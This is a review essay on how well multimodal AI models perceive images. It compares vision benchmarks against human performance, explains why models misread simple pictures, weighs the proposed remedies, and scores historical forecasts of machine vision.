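Models can draw on what they have read to answer many of the questions in the benchmarks that Rasheed and colleagues used. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, tried to remove that help. They used textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development to draw up 22 types of puzzle that need almost no language or knowledge. In a typical puzzle, the model must find where each of three tangled lines ends. Others involve mazes, folded paper, shadows, stacks of blocks and finding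 the odd one out. Two experts checked that each of the 388 questions had one clear answer.

In January 2026 the best model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answered 49.7% of the questions correctly, averaged over three runs. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The difference between people and models was largest on some of the simplest tasks. When asked to count the blocks in a stack, including blocks hidden behind others, the adults made no mistakes, but no model got more than about a fifth of the questions right. On mazes, people scored 95% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 30%.

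Chen and colleagues also gave children a 20-question version of the test, short enough to fit into one school lesson. They recruited 20 children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini 3 Pro scored consistently above that level, but it trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points.

This comparison made BabyVision well known, but it is small. The test had 20 questions, so a gap of 20 percentage points is four questions, and all the children came from one school. The results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks "effortlessly". If Gemini 3 Pro was 20 points behind the six-year-olds, it scored at most 80%, and the average three-year-old scored less than that. The result for adults is much more reliable because they answered all 388 questions.

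Later models have closed most of the gap, according to their developers. NVIDIA, which offers Kimi K3 to its customers, lists a developer-supplied score of 85.7% for the model on BabyVision, 36 percentage points above January's best score and about 8 below the adults' score. ByteDance Seed, the research group of TikTok's parent company, reports that its Seed2.0 models had the best results of their time.

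However, Kimi K3 could write and run Python programs during the test. A program can enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or trace a line by its colour, so the score measures the model and its tools together. That is reasonable for forecasting what machines can do, but it doesn't show how much the model's own sight has improved. The questions have also been public since January, and several of the people who wrote them work for Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3. Neither fact shows a problem with the result, but both are reasons to check whether the score holds up on new puzzles of the same kind.

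### Tests built around the models' mistakes

To build *PerceptionBench*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the first error in each wrong answer that leading models had given on 42 existing benchmarks. They grouped the perception errors under ten basic abilities and wrote 3,000 new questions, each of which tests one ability and requires little reasoning or knowledge. In July 2026 none of the sixteen models they tested reached 60%. On average the models did worst on questions that test whether they report things that are not in the picture. Models with similar overall scores often had quite different strengths.

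Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, checked more carefully that people find the questions easy. A question stayed in the test only if three adults, working independently and without special knowledge, each answered it correctly within 60 seconds. They could zoom in on the picture but not alter it. The researchers also removed questions that a model could answer without the picture, and then those that had become too easy for models. For the second step, they do not say which models they used or what counted as too easy.

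The finished test has 2,876 questions, about 70% of which concern reading text or interpreting shapes and charts. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65.6%, followed by Qwen 3.8-Max at 63.9%. Each model had three tries at every question and needed only one correct answer, so these scores overstate how well the models do on a single try.

Counting was by far the hardest ability. GPT-6 Astra solved 27.5% of the counting questions in three tries, and no other model did better. Su and colleagues also ran an earlier set of eight models, and 62% of the counting questions were never solved by any of them. In one example, the model has to count the rings in a picture that are exactly the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra gave 56, 78 and 121. That is a serious failure, but the question is a strange example of an easy task, because a person would have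 to find and count nearly two rings a second to finish within the 60-second limit.

### Simple questions asked many times

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested whether models get simple questions right every time. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group are close variants, with different names, colours or layouts. One question shows a table of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. About 58% of the questions include a picture and the rest are text alone.

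This test includes the leading models of late 2026. Each model answered every question six times. From those answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times.

| Model | Single answers correct | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, visual groups | All 16 correct, arithmetic and symbol groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
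| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.7% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% | 83.3% |

Requiring 16 correct answers makes small error rates look large. If a model got 97.8% of its answers right and its mistakes fell at random, it would complete 16 in a row only 70% of the time:

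0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%. It missed about 11 of the 544 questions on practically every try and answered nearly all the others correctly every time, so it lost points on a few particular pictures and puzzles and hardly at all through inconsistent answers. The other models were less consistent. Averaged over the 18 models in the test, about half of the lost points came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

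Vision was the weakest area for most of the leading models. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 97.5% of the arithmetic and symbol groups but only 69.9% of the visual ones. At the low reasoning setting, it completed 55.1% and 66.8%, so reasoning for longer helped greatly with arithmetic and symbols but hardly at all with vision. With only 51 visual groups, each model's visual score could easily be ten points too high or too low, but nearly all of the 18 models did worse on visual groups than on arithmetic ones.

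Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of all wrong answers to errors of visual perception, based on Claude Fable 5.2's sorting of the wrong answers by cause. Gemini 4 Carbon sorted them again and got 72%. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). Many wrong answers were close, such as a count that was off by one.

Questions with pictures accounted for 73% of the errors, but they make up 58% of the test, so they would have accounted for about 58% of the errors even if they were no harder than the other questions. The 73% also covers all 18 models, and the two weakest, both small models built for speed, gave a third of the wrong answers. The table above is a better guide to the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on the visual groups as on the reasoning and language groups, where it completed 88.9%.

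Four people, each working alone with only pen and paper, answered the first question of every group, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. The leading models did better than these people on individual answers, even though Kelly and colleagues designed the test to be hard for models.

Nobody asked people to answer all four variants four times. If a person had a 90.8% chance of being right each time and the mistakes fell at random, they would get all 16 answers in a group right only 21% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because people's mistakes also cluster on particular questions, but there is no reason to assume it would be near 100%. The models' consistency scores show that they are not fully dependable, but give little evidence about whether they are less dependable than people.

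### Why the results conflict

GPT-6 Astra was tested in three of these studies. It got 96.8% of single answers right in Humanity's First Exam but solved only 65.6% of HumanSightBench with three tries. At reading text, it scored 98.1 in the study by Rasheed and colleagues, level with people, but 58.0% on the HumanSightBench questions about text. At counting, it scored 82.7 in that study and 27.5% on HumanSightBench. Since the model was the same, most of these differences must come from the questions.

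Researchers who want a test that separates good models from better ones discard questions that every model answers correctly. A test for human-level sight also discards questions that people get wrong. Both steps are sensible, but together they can produce a gap where none existed. Suppose, for illustration, that people and a model each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and that their mistakes are unrelated:

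- Dropping the 100 questions that people got wrong leaves 900, of which the model gets 810 right and 90 wrong.
- Dropping 720 of those 810 as too easy for the model leaves 180, of which the model gets 90 right.

On the finished test, people score 100% and the model scores 50%, although the two were equally good at the original questions.

How much this matters depends on how the researchers selected the questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question if any one of a handful of models, including a small and fast one, failed it once in four tries. That is a low bar, and 16 of the 18 models they later tested came out after they had finished collecting questions, so it is not surprising that the best of these did well. Su and colleagues selected questions using unnamed models and an unstated rule, and they admit that this makes the effect on their scores impossible to estimate. In PerceptionBench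 the selection came earlier, because it covers ten abilities that models were already getting wrong. Rasheed and colleagues did not filter individual questions this way, but they preferred benchmarks that current models had not yet mastered, so their results leave out much of what models do easily.

BabyVision is the least affected. Chen and colleagues started from children's books and tests of visual development, and they don't mention removing questions that models could answer. The 44-percentage-point gap between the best model and adults in January 2026 was therefore real for puzzles of this kind. This gap also shrank the fastest, if Kimi K3's score holds up.

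Selecting questions changes the proportion of hard ones in a test, but it does not cause a model to misread a picture that three adults read correctly within a minute. HumanSightBench contains nearly a thousand questions that GPT-6 Astra failed three times in a row, which is evidence of real weaknesses. Counting crowded objects is among the worst in every study that measured it separately. These failures do not show how often the model would give wrong answers about ordinary photographs that people send it.

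Human scores vary just as much. Individuals scored 80.3% on the opening questions of the groups before Kelly and colleagues removed questions that people found hard and those with faulty answers, and 90.8% afterwards, with the same people and the same answers. In HumanSightBench, the three reviewers score 100% by definition, because any question that one of them got wrong was revised, checked again or thrown out. This is a good way to find questions people can answer, but a new group of adults would not score 100% on them, so the gap between GPT-6 Astra's 65.6% and a perfect score overstates how far the model is from a typical person.

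A model can score higher than people on a whole exam and still do worse on the visual questions. On the candidate questions for Humanity's First Exam, people were most accurate on the visual ones (84%) and least accurate on arithmetic and symbols (76%). Three of the four people asked for the capital letters in a sentence added or missed one. The models were almost perfect at arithmetic and symbols and weakest at vision. The 90.8% combines both kinds of question, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra sees as well as the people who took the test.

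The results also differ because the scoring rules differ. A model that gets a question right half the time will earn the point 87.5% of the time if it needs one success in three tries, as in HumanSightBench, but only about 6% of the time if it must be right on all of four tries.

The evidence is strongest where tests with different kinds of selection agree. The best models of late 2026 read clear text and ordinary charts about as well as people do, and GPT-6 Astra matched people at judging positions in a flat picture. People are still better at counting many similar objects and working out three-dimensional layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 may have narrowed those gaps, but none of the other studies tested either model. The evidence for this is that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 90.2% of the visual groups in Humanity's First Exam, compared with 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

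A fairer comparison would test models and people on the same pictures, chosen without regard to what is hard for either. Shankar and colleagues did roughly that for naming objects. None of these tests does so for the much wider range of questions that people now ask multimodal models.

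## Why do models that reason well still misread simple pictures?

A multimodal model turns a picture into numbers in several steps before it writes anything, and each step can lose detail. Researchers disagree about which step matters most. Good reasoning can also hide the loss. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2026) examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet's working on 150 diagram puzzles and found that it had misread something in the picture in 29% of its correct answers.

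### How a picture reaches the language model

In most multimodal models, a small network connects the vision encoder to the language model. The encoder produces a list of numbers for each patch of the picture, and the network converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words.

Take a square photograph that measures 3,360 pixels on each side, and a version of OpenAI's CLIP encoder that accepts pictures of 336 by 336 pixels and uses patches of 14 by 14. Software first shrinks the photograph tenfold in each direction, so every new pixel is an average of 100 old ones. The encoder then cuts it into:

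(336 ÷ 14) × (336 ÷ 14) = 24 × 24 = 576 patches

Each patch contains 14 × 14 pixels in three colours, or 588 numbers, which the encoder turns into a list of 1,024. But the same area of the original photograph was 140 × 140 pixels, or 58,800 numbers. A printed letter that was 50 pixels tall is now 5 pixels tall, and a wire that was 8 pixels thick is now less than one pixel thick.

In this example, shrinking the picture destroys most of the fine detail before the encoder starts. A list of 1,024 numbers can, in principle, hold everything left in the patch, so what the encoder keeps depends on its training. Many newer models accept larger pictures, but doubling the width and height produces four times as many patches for the language model to process.

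The language model passes the lists through dozens of layers in turn. *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) summarises research indicating that the early layers gather general information about the picture, the middle layers combine it with the question, and the late layers prepare the next word of the answer. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found in *What's in the Image?* that models store information about the whole image in the numbers that represent the words of the question. The encoder usually runs only once, so although the model can draw on different patches as it writes its answer, it can't get a sharper view of any of them without a tool for zooming in.

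### Encoders that learned from captions

A caption such as "a dog on a lawn" fits the picture whichever way the dog is facing, so training CLIP to match pictures with captions did little to make it encode the direction.

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of pictures that CLIP confused, by comparing it with DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures alone. They kept pairs that CLIP encoded almost identically, with a similarity above 0.95 (where 1 is a perfect match), but that DINOv2 encoded clearly differently, with a similarity below 0.6. They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

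People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model earned a point only if it was right about both pictures in a pair, which would happen a quarter of the time by guessing. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini did worse than guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people. Two open models that use CLIP tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP itself. Larger encoders with more training data improved clearly on only two of nine kinds of detail, colour and the state an object is in. Higher resolution hardly helped either. When Tong and colleagues tested CLIP on its own, its average score rose from 19.3% at 224 pixels to 20.0% at 336.

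This is good evidence that CLIP loses details that people notice at once, but it doesn't show how many everyday mistakes come from the encoder, because the test contains only pictures that CLIP confuses. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues switched off parts of the language model's processing in three models with CLIP-based encoders. They concluded that CLIP still supplies meaningful information in a form the language model can read directly, and that the language model can make up for some of what is missing.

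### Detail that the language model doesn't use

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open multimodal models with their own encoders on six visual tasks. In one task, a point is marked in a picture and the model must say which of four points in another picture corresponds to it. Researchers can answer without the language model by choosing the point for which the encoder's numbers are most similar to those for the marked point. The encoders, read directly, did far better than the complete models, which often scored little better than chance when answering in words.

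Fu and colleagues then tested three explanations. To test whether the visual information deteriorates on its way through the language model, they trained small programs, called probes, to read the answer from the numbers at each layer. The probes were about as accurate as the encoder alone, so the information was still there. To test whether the wording of the question was at fault, they tuned the prompt automatically, which helped only a little. Finally, they retrained one part of the model at a time. Retraining the language model improved the answers more than retraining the encoder or the connecting network, according to the project page of *Hidden in plain sight*.

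Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They used the model's internal signals to find the part of the picture that contained the evidence, then highlighted it. Accuracy rose in four families of open models without retraining.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that it is easy to use. Researchers train a probe to answer one question, whereas a language model must identify from the wording which of many visual facts it needs. The findings also come from open models, because researchers can't inspect the inside of GPT, Claude or Gemini in this way. They are compatible with the evidence against CLIP, since an encoder may lose the direction a dog is facing but keep the depth of a scene, which the language model may then fail to use.

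### Answers from memory

A language model learns from many examples in its training text that chickens have two legs, and it may answer from that knowledge instead of from the picture. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models are Biased* with slightly altered pictures of familiar things, such as a puma with five legs, an Adidas logo with four stripes or a chessboard with an extra row. They asked five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

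The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but only 17% of those about the altered ones. Accuracy on the altered ones was 2% for animals' legs, 6% for logos and 26% for chess pieces. About 76% of all answers would have been correct for the normal version. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

The perfect score on the normal pictures doesn't show that the models can count, since they could have answered those from memory too. Poor counting might therefore explain some of the failures, but it can't easily explain most of them. The altered pictures usually differed from the normal ones by a single leg, stripe or row. A model that simply miscounted by one would be too high about as often as too low, so it would give the familiar number in only about half of its wrong answers. In fact, more than four-fifths of the wrong answers were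 the familiar number.

Two further experiments also suggest that the models rely on memory. Removing the background, which helps to identify the subject, raised accuracy from 17% to 38%. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points. Vo and colleagues also trained a probe on the leg-counting pictures, and it recovered the answer from the encoders' output with 95% accuracy, so the encoders had preserved the necessary detail, at least for these pictures.

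Models can also be misled by a pattern within the picture. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, then changed one cell. The models gave the right number for that cell only 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers followed the surrounding pattern. The researchers had invented the grids, so the models could not have learned the answer from text on the internet.

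Models show the same weakness on optical illusions. In a well-known illusion, two equal circles appear to differ in size because of the circles around them. Vo and colleagues altered illusions of this sort so that the sizes really did differ and the textbook answer was wrong. The models were right only 24% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) confirms that many models keep the same answer after the picture has changed, so a high score on famous illusions may reflect only what the model learned about them from text.

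### One look where people take many

People inspect a complicated picture by moving their eyes, and what they find in one place affects where they look next. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a test in which one look is rarely enough. Its 17 tasks include counting the separate loops in a tangle of ropes, following one rope and listing the labels it passes, and finding small differences between two panels.

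A program first draws each puzzle with exact shapes and positions, so the correct answer is known. An image generator then makes the drawing look like a photograph, for example by turning curves into ropes on driftwood. The shapes and positions are irregular, so that a model can't describe the picture once in words and work from the description. Twenty scattered dots alone have 190 pairwise relations:

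20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190

In July 2026, the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of the 85 puzzles, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about 34 seconds per puzzle. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4%, and it scored the same when it wasn't given the picture.

The mistakes followed a few patterns. In counting tasks, the models missed a larger share of the objects as the number grew. In three tasks that required following a path in order, they usually went wrong within the first two steps, and no path was entirely correct in any of the 18 test runs. In two of the comparison tasks, they tended to report no change. GPT-5.5 missed 73% of the real differences with reasoning off and all of them with reasoning set to medium or higher.

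Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack active observation, which means returning to a picture to form and check guesses. The models' design allows for it, since the language model can draw on different patches as it reasons. But the results don't show that its absence is the main cause of the errors. The models often failed at the first step along a rope, which should take only one look. They would fail this way if the patches lacked detail or the language model didn't use it. The test also has only five puzzles per task and gives no credit for near misses, so when the answer is 12, a count of 11 scores zero, just like a count of 3.

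A position paper by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *The Systemic Lack of Agency in Visual Reasoning*, gives clearer evidence that models don't search for the information a question requires. For example, the researchers showed models a photograph of a badge and a coin of known size, and asked how wide the badge was without mentioning the coin. The models could recognise such reference objects almost perfectly when asked about them, and the commercial ones could supply the relevant facts 96% of the time. But accuracy dropped significantly when the question didn't name the useful object.

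### Recognising things better than outlining them

A model can recognize a crack in a photograph of a wall without being able to mark where the crack runs. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 54 traditional computer vision tasks, such as outlining objects, marking what changed between two pictures and drawing the layout of a room. The model can zoom in on the picture, add a grid or adjust the contrast, but it must then write a program that draws the answer. The program has no access to the picture, so it can't use ordinary image-processing software to find the answer and must rely on what the model saw and wrote into the code.

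Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100 in November 2026, the highest of ten models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2, and the next model scored 37.8. Some checks cover only the drawing's general content, while others compare the drawing closely with the correct answer. On tasks with both kinds of check, every model earned more credit for general content than for pixel-level accuracy. The gap ranged from 14.0 points for GPT-6.1 Sol to 36.4 points for GLM-5.3-Flash.

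The three leading models traced all 11 glands in a microscope image, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max drew 12 straight strips in roughly the right area and scored 3.5. Photographs and other real images were harder than computer-drawn ones. Gemini averaged 40.8 on the 14 tasks with real images and 73.8 on the other 40, though the tasks also differed. On one picture of the blood vessels in a retina, a specialist program scored 97.5 and the best general-purpose model scored 18.8.

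Tang and colleagues point out that the gap doesn't show whether a model misperceived the position, forgot it or wrote a poor program. Their results include no human score, and a person typing in the coordinates of 11 glands would also lose points on precision. So MarrBench shows how much harder outlining is than recognising for these models, but not how far they are from human performance. The total scores mean less than the gap, because the researchers adjusted the difficulty of the computer-drawn tasks so that one model, Kimi K3, would score between 25 and 65 during development.

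### What the remedies gain and cost

The proposed remedies differ greatly in how much they help. "Altered pictures" in the table means the test by Vo and colleagues.

| Remedy | Model and test | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest reasoning instead of none | GPT-5.5, ActiveVision | 2.4% | 10.6% | Nearly 100 times the price per puzzle |
| Writing and running vision code | GPT-5.5, ActiveVision | 10.6% | 37.6% | $2.74 and 12.5 minutes per puzzle |
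| Writing and running vision code | Claude Fable 5, ActiveVision | 3.5% | 50.6% | $7.63 and 13.9 minutes per puzzle |
| Optional zooming and code | o4-mini, altered pictures | 23.2% | 25.1% | Not given |
| Removing the background | Average of five models, altered pictures | 17.1% | 38.1% | An extra step to cut out the subject |
| Running some layers twice | Qwen3-VL-8B, average of six tests | 76.8 | 78.1 | About a quarter more work in the layers per word |

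Longer reasoning helped little on these tests. Claude Fable 5 did no better on ActiveVision when it spent 31 times as much per puzzle. On the altered pictures, Vo and colleagues found that accuracy on some of the questions rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. Step-by-step reasoning can even hurt, and Kanade and Ganu suggest this is because it turns the picture into words, which leave things out. A model can then reason correctly from a wrong description and still get the wrong answer.

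Letting the model write vision code helped far more, but unevenly. A program can crop two shapes and measure how they differ, and the three coding systems in ActiveVision solved 43% to 66% of the matching and comparison puzzles. Path-following puzzles were harder. The system built on GPT-5.5 solved 1 of 25, and the one built on Claude Fable 5 solved 10. None of the three systems ever counted the tangled loops correctly.

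The code often failed because it misread shadows and textures, and the models didn't catch the errors. In one maze, the code classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor and joined two openings that the hedge separated. The model had an image of the false path but still accepted the result. A person would probably have seen the mistake at a glance. Catching such errors takes the same visual ability that the code is meant to replace.

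Tools also don't help if the model doesn't use them. On the altered pictures, o4-mini used its tools for only 30% of the questions, which helps explain why it gained just two points. Simple image processing can work well when someone knows what the problem is. In *SemVink* (2025), models couldn't find content hidden in the overall pattern of a picture, which people find by looking from farther away. The models could find it after software shrank the picture, which removed distracting detail.

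The least demanding internal change is to run some of the model's layers again. Yang and colleagues repeated the layers that attended most to the picture, hoping to make the model attend to it again. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised accuracy from 88.9% to 89.3% on a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, but repeating randomly chosen layers from the same range raised it to 89.2%. Most of the small gain therefore seems to come from the extra computation rather than from the choice of layers.

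Changes in training have had mixed results. Models that had learned to count, including the tiny Moondream-2B, averaged 36% on the altered pictures, about twice the average of the five leading models. Kanade and Ganu gained only about 11% by training a model on their own kind of visual puzzle. Tong and colleagues added DINOv2 to a model that used CLIP. When they blended the two encoders' numbers, a larger share of DINOv2 improved the model's answers about visual detail but made it worse at following instructions. Supplying both sets of numbers side by side avoided this, but gave the language model twice as many lists to process. Their test favours adding DINOv2, since the test contains only pictures that DINOv2 can tell apart.

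### What the newest models have improved

The loss of detail in the encoder appears to have shrunk the most. Yang and colleagues report that InternVL3.5-14B, a fairly small open model, correctly answers 80.7% of the questions in Tong and colleagues' test. Humans scored 95.7%, also counted question by question. Zhang and colleagues describe that test and others like it as largely saturated for the leading models, meaning that these models' scores are too close to the maximum to tell them apart.

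Reliance on memory has probably decreased too, at least in the best models. GPT-5 and Grok-4 still did badly on the altered pictures in 2025. Rasheed and colleagues included the same test in their 2026 study, apparently as one of three that make up the counting score, on which GPT-6 Astra reached 82.7. If that score is a simple average, GPT-6 Astra must have got at least 48% on the altered pictures even if it was perfect on the other two tests:

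3 × 82.7 − 2 × 100 = 48.1

The best model in the original study scored 20%.

A few models have become better at locating objects precisely, but most are still poor at it. GPT-6 Astra finds objects in crowded pictures better than a specialist program does, and the top three models on MarrBench earned 60% to 67% of the credit for pixel-level accuracy. Their lead of more than 22 points over the fourth model suggests that this ability is recent and not yet widespread.

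It is harder to say whether the newest models look more actively, because Zhang and colleagues ran ActiveVision before GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 came out. MarrBench let models choose what to view, and GPT-6.1 Sol used an average of 94 views per task, most of them close-ups. On a photograph of a faulty circuit board, Gemini 4 Argon used 70 views, checked its drawing against the picture and found both defects, while Claude Opus 5.5 used 7 views and missed a thin faulty trace. But DeepSeek V4 Flash used even more views than GPT-6.1 Sol, about 100 per task, and finished last with 12.1 points.

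## Did machine vision arrive sooner or later than forecast?

People have more often called machine vision close or far off than given a date for it. Four sets of dated forecasts are precise enough to score at least partly. Papert (1966), in *The Summer Vision Project*, set out what a group at MIT meant to achieve in one summer. Moravec made several predictions between the 1970s and 1998 of when computers would be powerful enough for a human-level robot. A 2014 strip of the webcomic xkcd estimated that a program to recognise birds would take five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which AI researchers predicted dates for a list of milestones, some of them visual. The table also includes an undated forecast by Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, because later writers have kept returning to it.

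| Forecast | Made | Target | Due | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer Vision Project | July 1966 | Pick out balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background | July 1966 | About 1970, for bricks | About 4 years too early |
| Summer Vision Project | July 1966 | Name everyday objects such as tools and cups | August 1966 | 2012 to 2015 | 46 to 49 years too early |
| Moravec | Late 1970s | 10¹² operations a second in a supercomputer | About 2000 | By 1997 | About right |
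| Moravec | Mid-1980s | 10¹³ operations a second for $10,000 | 2020 to 2030 | By 2017 | 3 to 13 years too late |
| Moravec | 1998 | 10¹⁴ operations a second for $1,000 | 2020s | 2020 to 2025 | None |
| Karpathy | October 2012 | Understand one photograph as a person does | No date | Disputable | Cannot be scored |
| xkcd | September 2014 | Tell whether a photograph shows a bird | September 2019 | By October 2014 | About 5 years too late |
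| Survey of researchers | 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | About 2022 | Not by 2025 | At least 3 years too early |
| Survey of researchers | 2016 | Film a scene, then show it from a very different angle | About 2028 | About 2023, in part | About 5 years too late |
| Survey of researchers | 2016 | Sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes | About 2023 | No pass mark | Cannot be scored |
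| Survey of researchers | 2016 | Recognise an object after seeing it once | About 2025 | No fair test | Cannot be scored |

The survey dates are medians for the year by which a milestone had an even chance of being feasible, so being off by a few years is a small error.

### The summer of 1966

In a memo dated 7 July 1966, Seymour Papert called for programs that would divide a picture from an electronic camera into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". The programs would then describe the shape and surface of each region, and name the objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones. The descriptions were hand-written rules. A cylinder, for instance, had one smooth convex face and a second face with four edges: a straight line, an outward curve, a parallel straight line and an inward curve.

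The goal for July was to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, with a single colour or texture on each face and a uniform background. In August the group would move on to objects with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

The story has been exaggerated in retelling. In the xkcd comic's hover text, Marvin Minsky, a founder of the MIT laboratory, gives the job to "a couple of undergrads" and expects them to finish by the end of the summer. Papert divided the work among eleven people and aimed for "a significant part of a visual system". The July goal turned out to be only a few years away. *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) still described the laboratory's vision work in detail, and by the end of 1970 a robot there could look at a simple structure of toy blocks and build a copy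 of it.

The August goals took far longer. Cups, hammers and screwdrivers are all among the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet contest. AlexNet won the contest in 2012, and a network first clearly beat a trained person at it in 2015. Papert's memo had scheduled this step for a few weeks after the blocks, so it was wrong by nearly half a century. There is no sign in the memo that he saw a difference in kind between recognizing blocks and recognizing these objects.

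### Moravec's dates

Moravec's forecasts were about hardware, and in 2004 he described how his dates had moved. In 1974 he thought that a trillion operations a second would match the brain, and that an Apollo-scale effort could reach that speed in about ten years by linking a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. By the end of the 1970s nobody had offered to fund this, and he thought it would take about 20 years with as much effort as the nuclear weapons laboratories put in. In the mid-1980s he gave up on a supercomputer for AI and predicted that a $10,000 machine would be powerful enough by 2020 or 2030. By the late 1990s he expected the same of a $1,000 personal computer by about 2030.

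The dates slipped partly because his estimate of what the brain does rose a hundredfold, from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second. His forecasts of when computers would reach a given speed were good. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 exceeded 10¹², and NVIDIA's V100 chip, which cost about $10,000, reached 10¹⁴ in 2017, ten times what he had predicted for that price by the 2020s. The RTX 5090, a graphics card for video games, is rated at about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. NVIDIA released it in January 2025 at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. Cheaper cards had reached 10¹⁴ by about 2020 if we count the less precise arithmetic that neural networks mostly use.

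Moravec's forecast for memory has not held. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 100 million megabytes, and expected memory to keep pace with processing speed as it always had. The RTX 5090 graphics card has 32,000 megabytes, about 3,000 times less than he allowed. A home computer can store more on its disks, but it reads them far too slowly to use all of that data every second.

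Moravec's 1998 essay implies a forecast for machine vision, although none of these dates refers to vision itself. The essay estimates that finding objects in clutter takes 10,000 MIPS. AI programs then had 500 MIPS, and that figure was doubling every year, so they would have reached 10,000 after another four or five doublings, by about 2003. Object recognition improved sharply in 2012, so on this reading the forecast was roughly nine years too early.

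### A photograph of Barack Obama

Karpathy's post appeared on 22 October 2012, within weeks of AlexNet's win. It is about a photograph in which a member of President Obama's staff weighs himself while Obama, behind him, puts a toe on the scale. *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) identifies the setting as a locker room at the University of Texas in 2010.

Karpathy listed what a viewer must work out to find this funny. Some of the people are reflections in mirrors. The scale covers only a few white pixels, so the viewer recognises it mostly from the man's pose. A foot pressing on a scale raises the reading, and the man can't see the foot. He will soon be puzzled by his weight, which people tend to be sensitive about, and the onlookers are smiling because they know this. It is funnier still because a president is doing it. (Karpathy took the locker room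 for a hallway, so even his own reading was not perfect.)

"We are very, very far and this depresses me," he wrote. He was pessimistic because the pixels held only a small part of the information needed to understand the picture. The rest was knowledge about scales, bodies and minds that nobody knew how to collect. He had heard the argument that more data and a few improvements to the learning method would be enough, but he didn't believe it. He suspected that a computer would need a body and years of experience in the world.

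In April 2022 DeepMind announced Flamingo, a model that could hold a conversation about a picture without special training for it (DeepMind, 2022). The reading notes *Flamingo* (2022) record that a conversation about Obama was among the examples then circulating on Twitter. A Yale lecture the next year, *Flamingo* (Azerbayev, 2023), opened with Karpathy's photograph as the challenge and returned to it after explaining the model. Flamingo's designers connected an already trained language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers to an already trained image encoder, and trained only the connecting parts, on pictures and text. In March 2023 OpenAI presented GPT-4 with an example closer to what Karpathy had in mind. The model explained that a photograph of a phone was funny because someone appeared to be charging it through a bulky old monitor plug.

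About ten years after the post, models without bodies were explaining visual jokes. Karpathy's guess that they would need bodies was wrong, at least for jokes of this sort. He was closer when he wrote that getting the right training data would be as hard as the reasoning. Much of the missing knowledge about scales and self-consciousness was in the enormous amounts of text used to train language models.

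Karpathy's forecast still can't be scored, because "very, very far" could mean ten years or a hundred, and he gave no test for whether a machine understands the image "as you or I do". The photograph is no longer a good test. His explanation of the joke has been online since 2012, so a newer model that explains it perfectly may be repeating him. New photographs with jokes that nobody has written about would be a fairer test.

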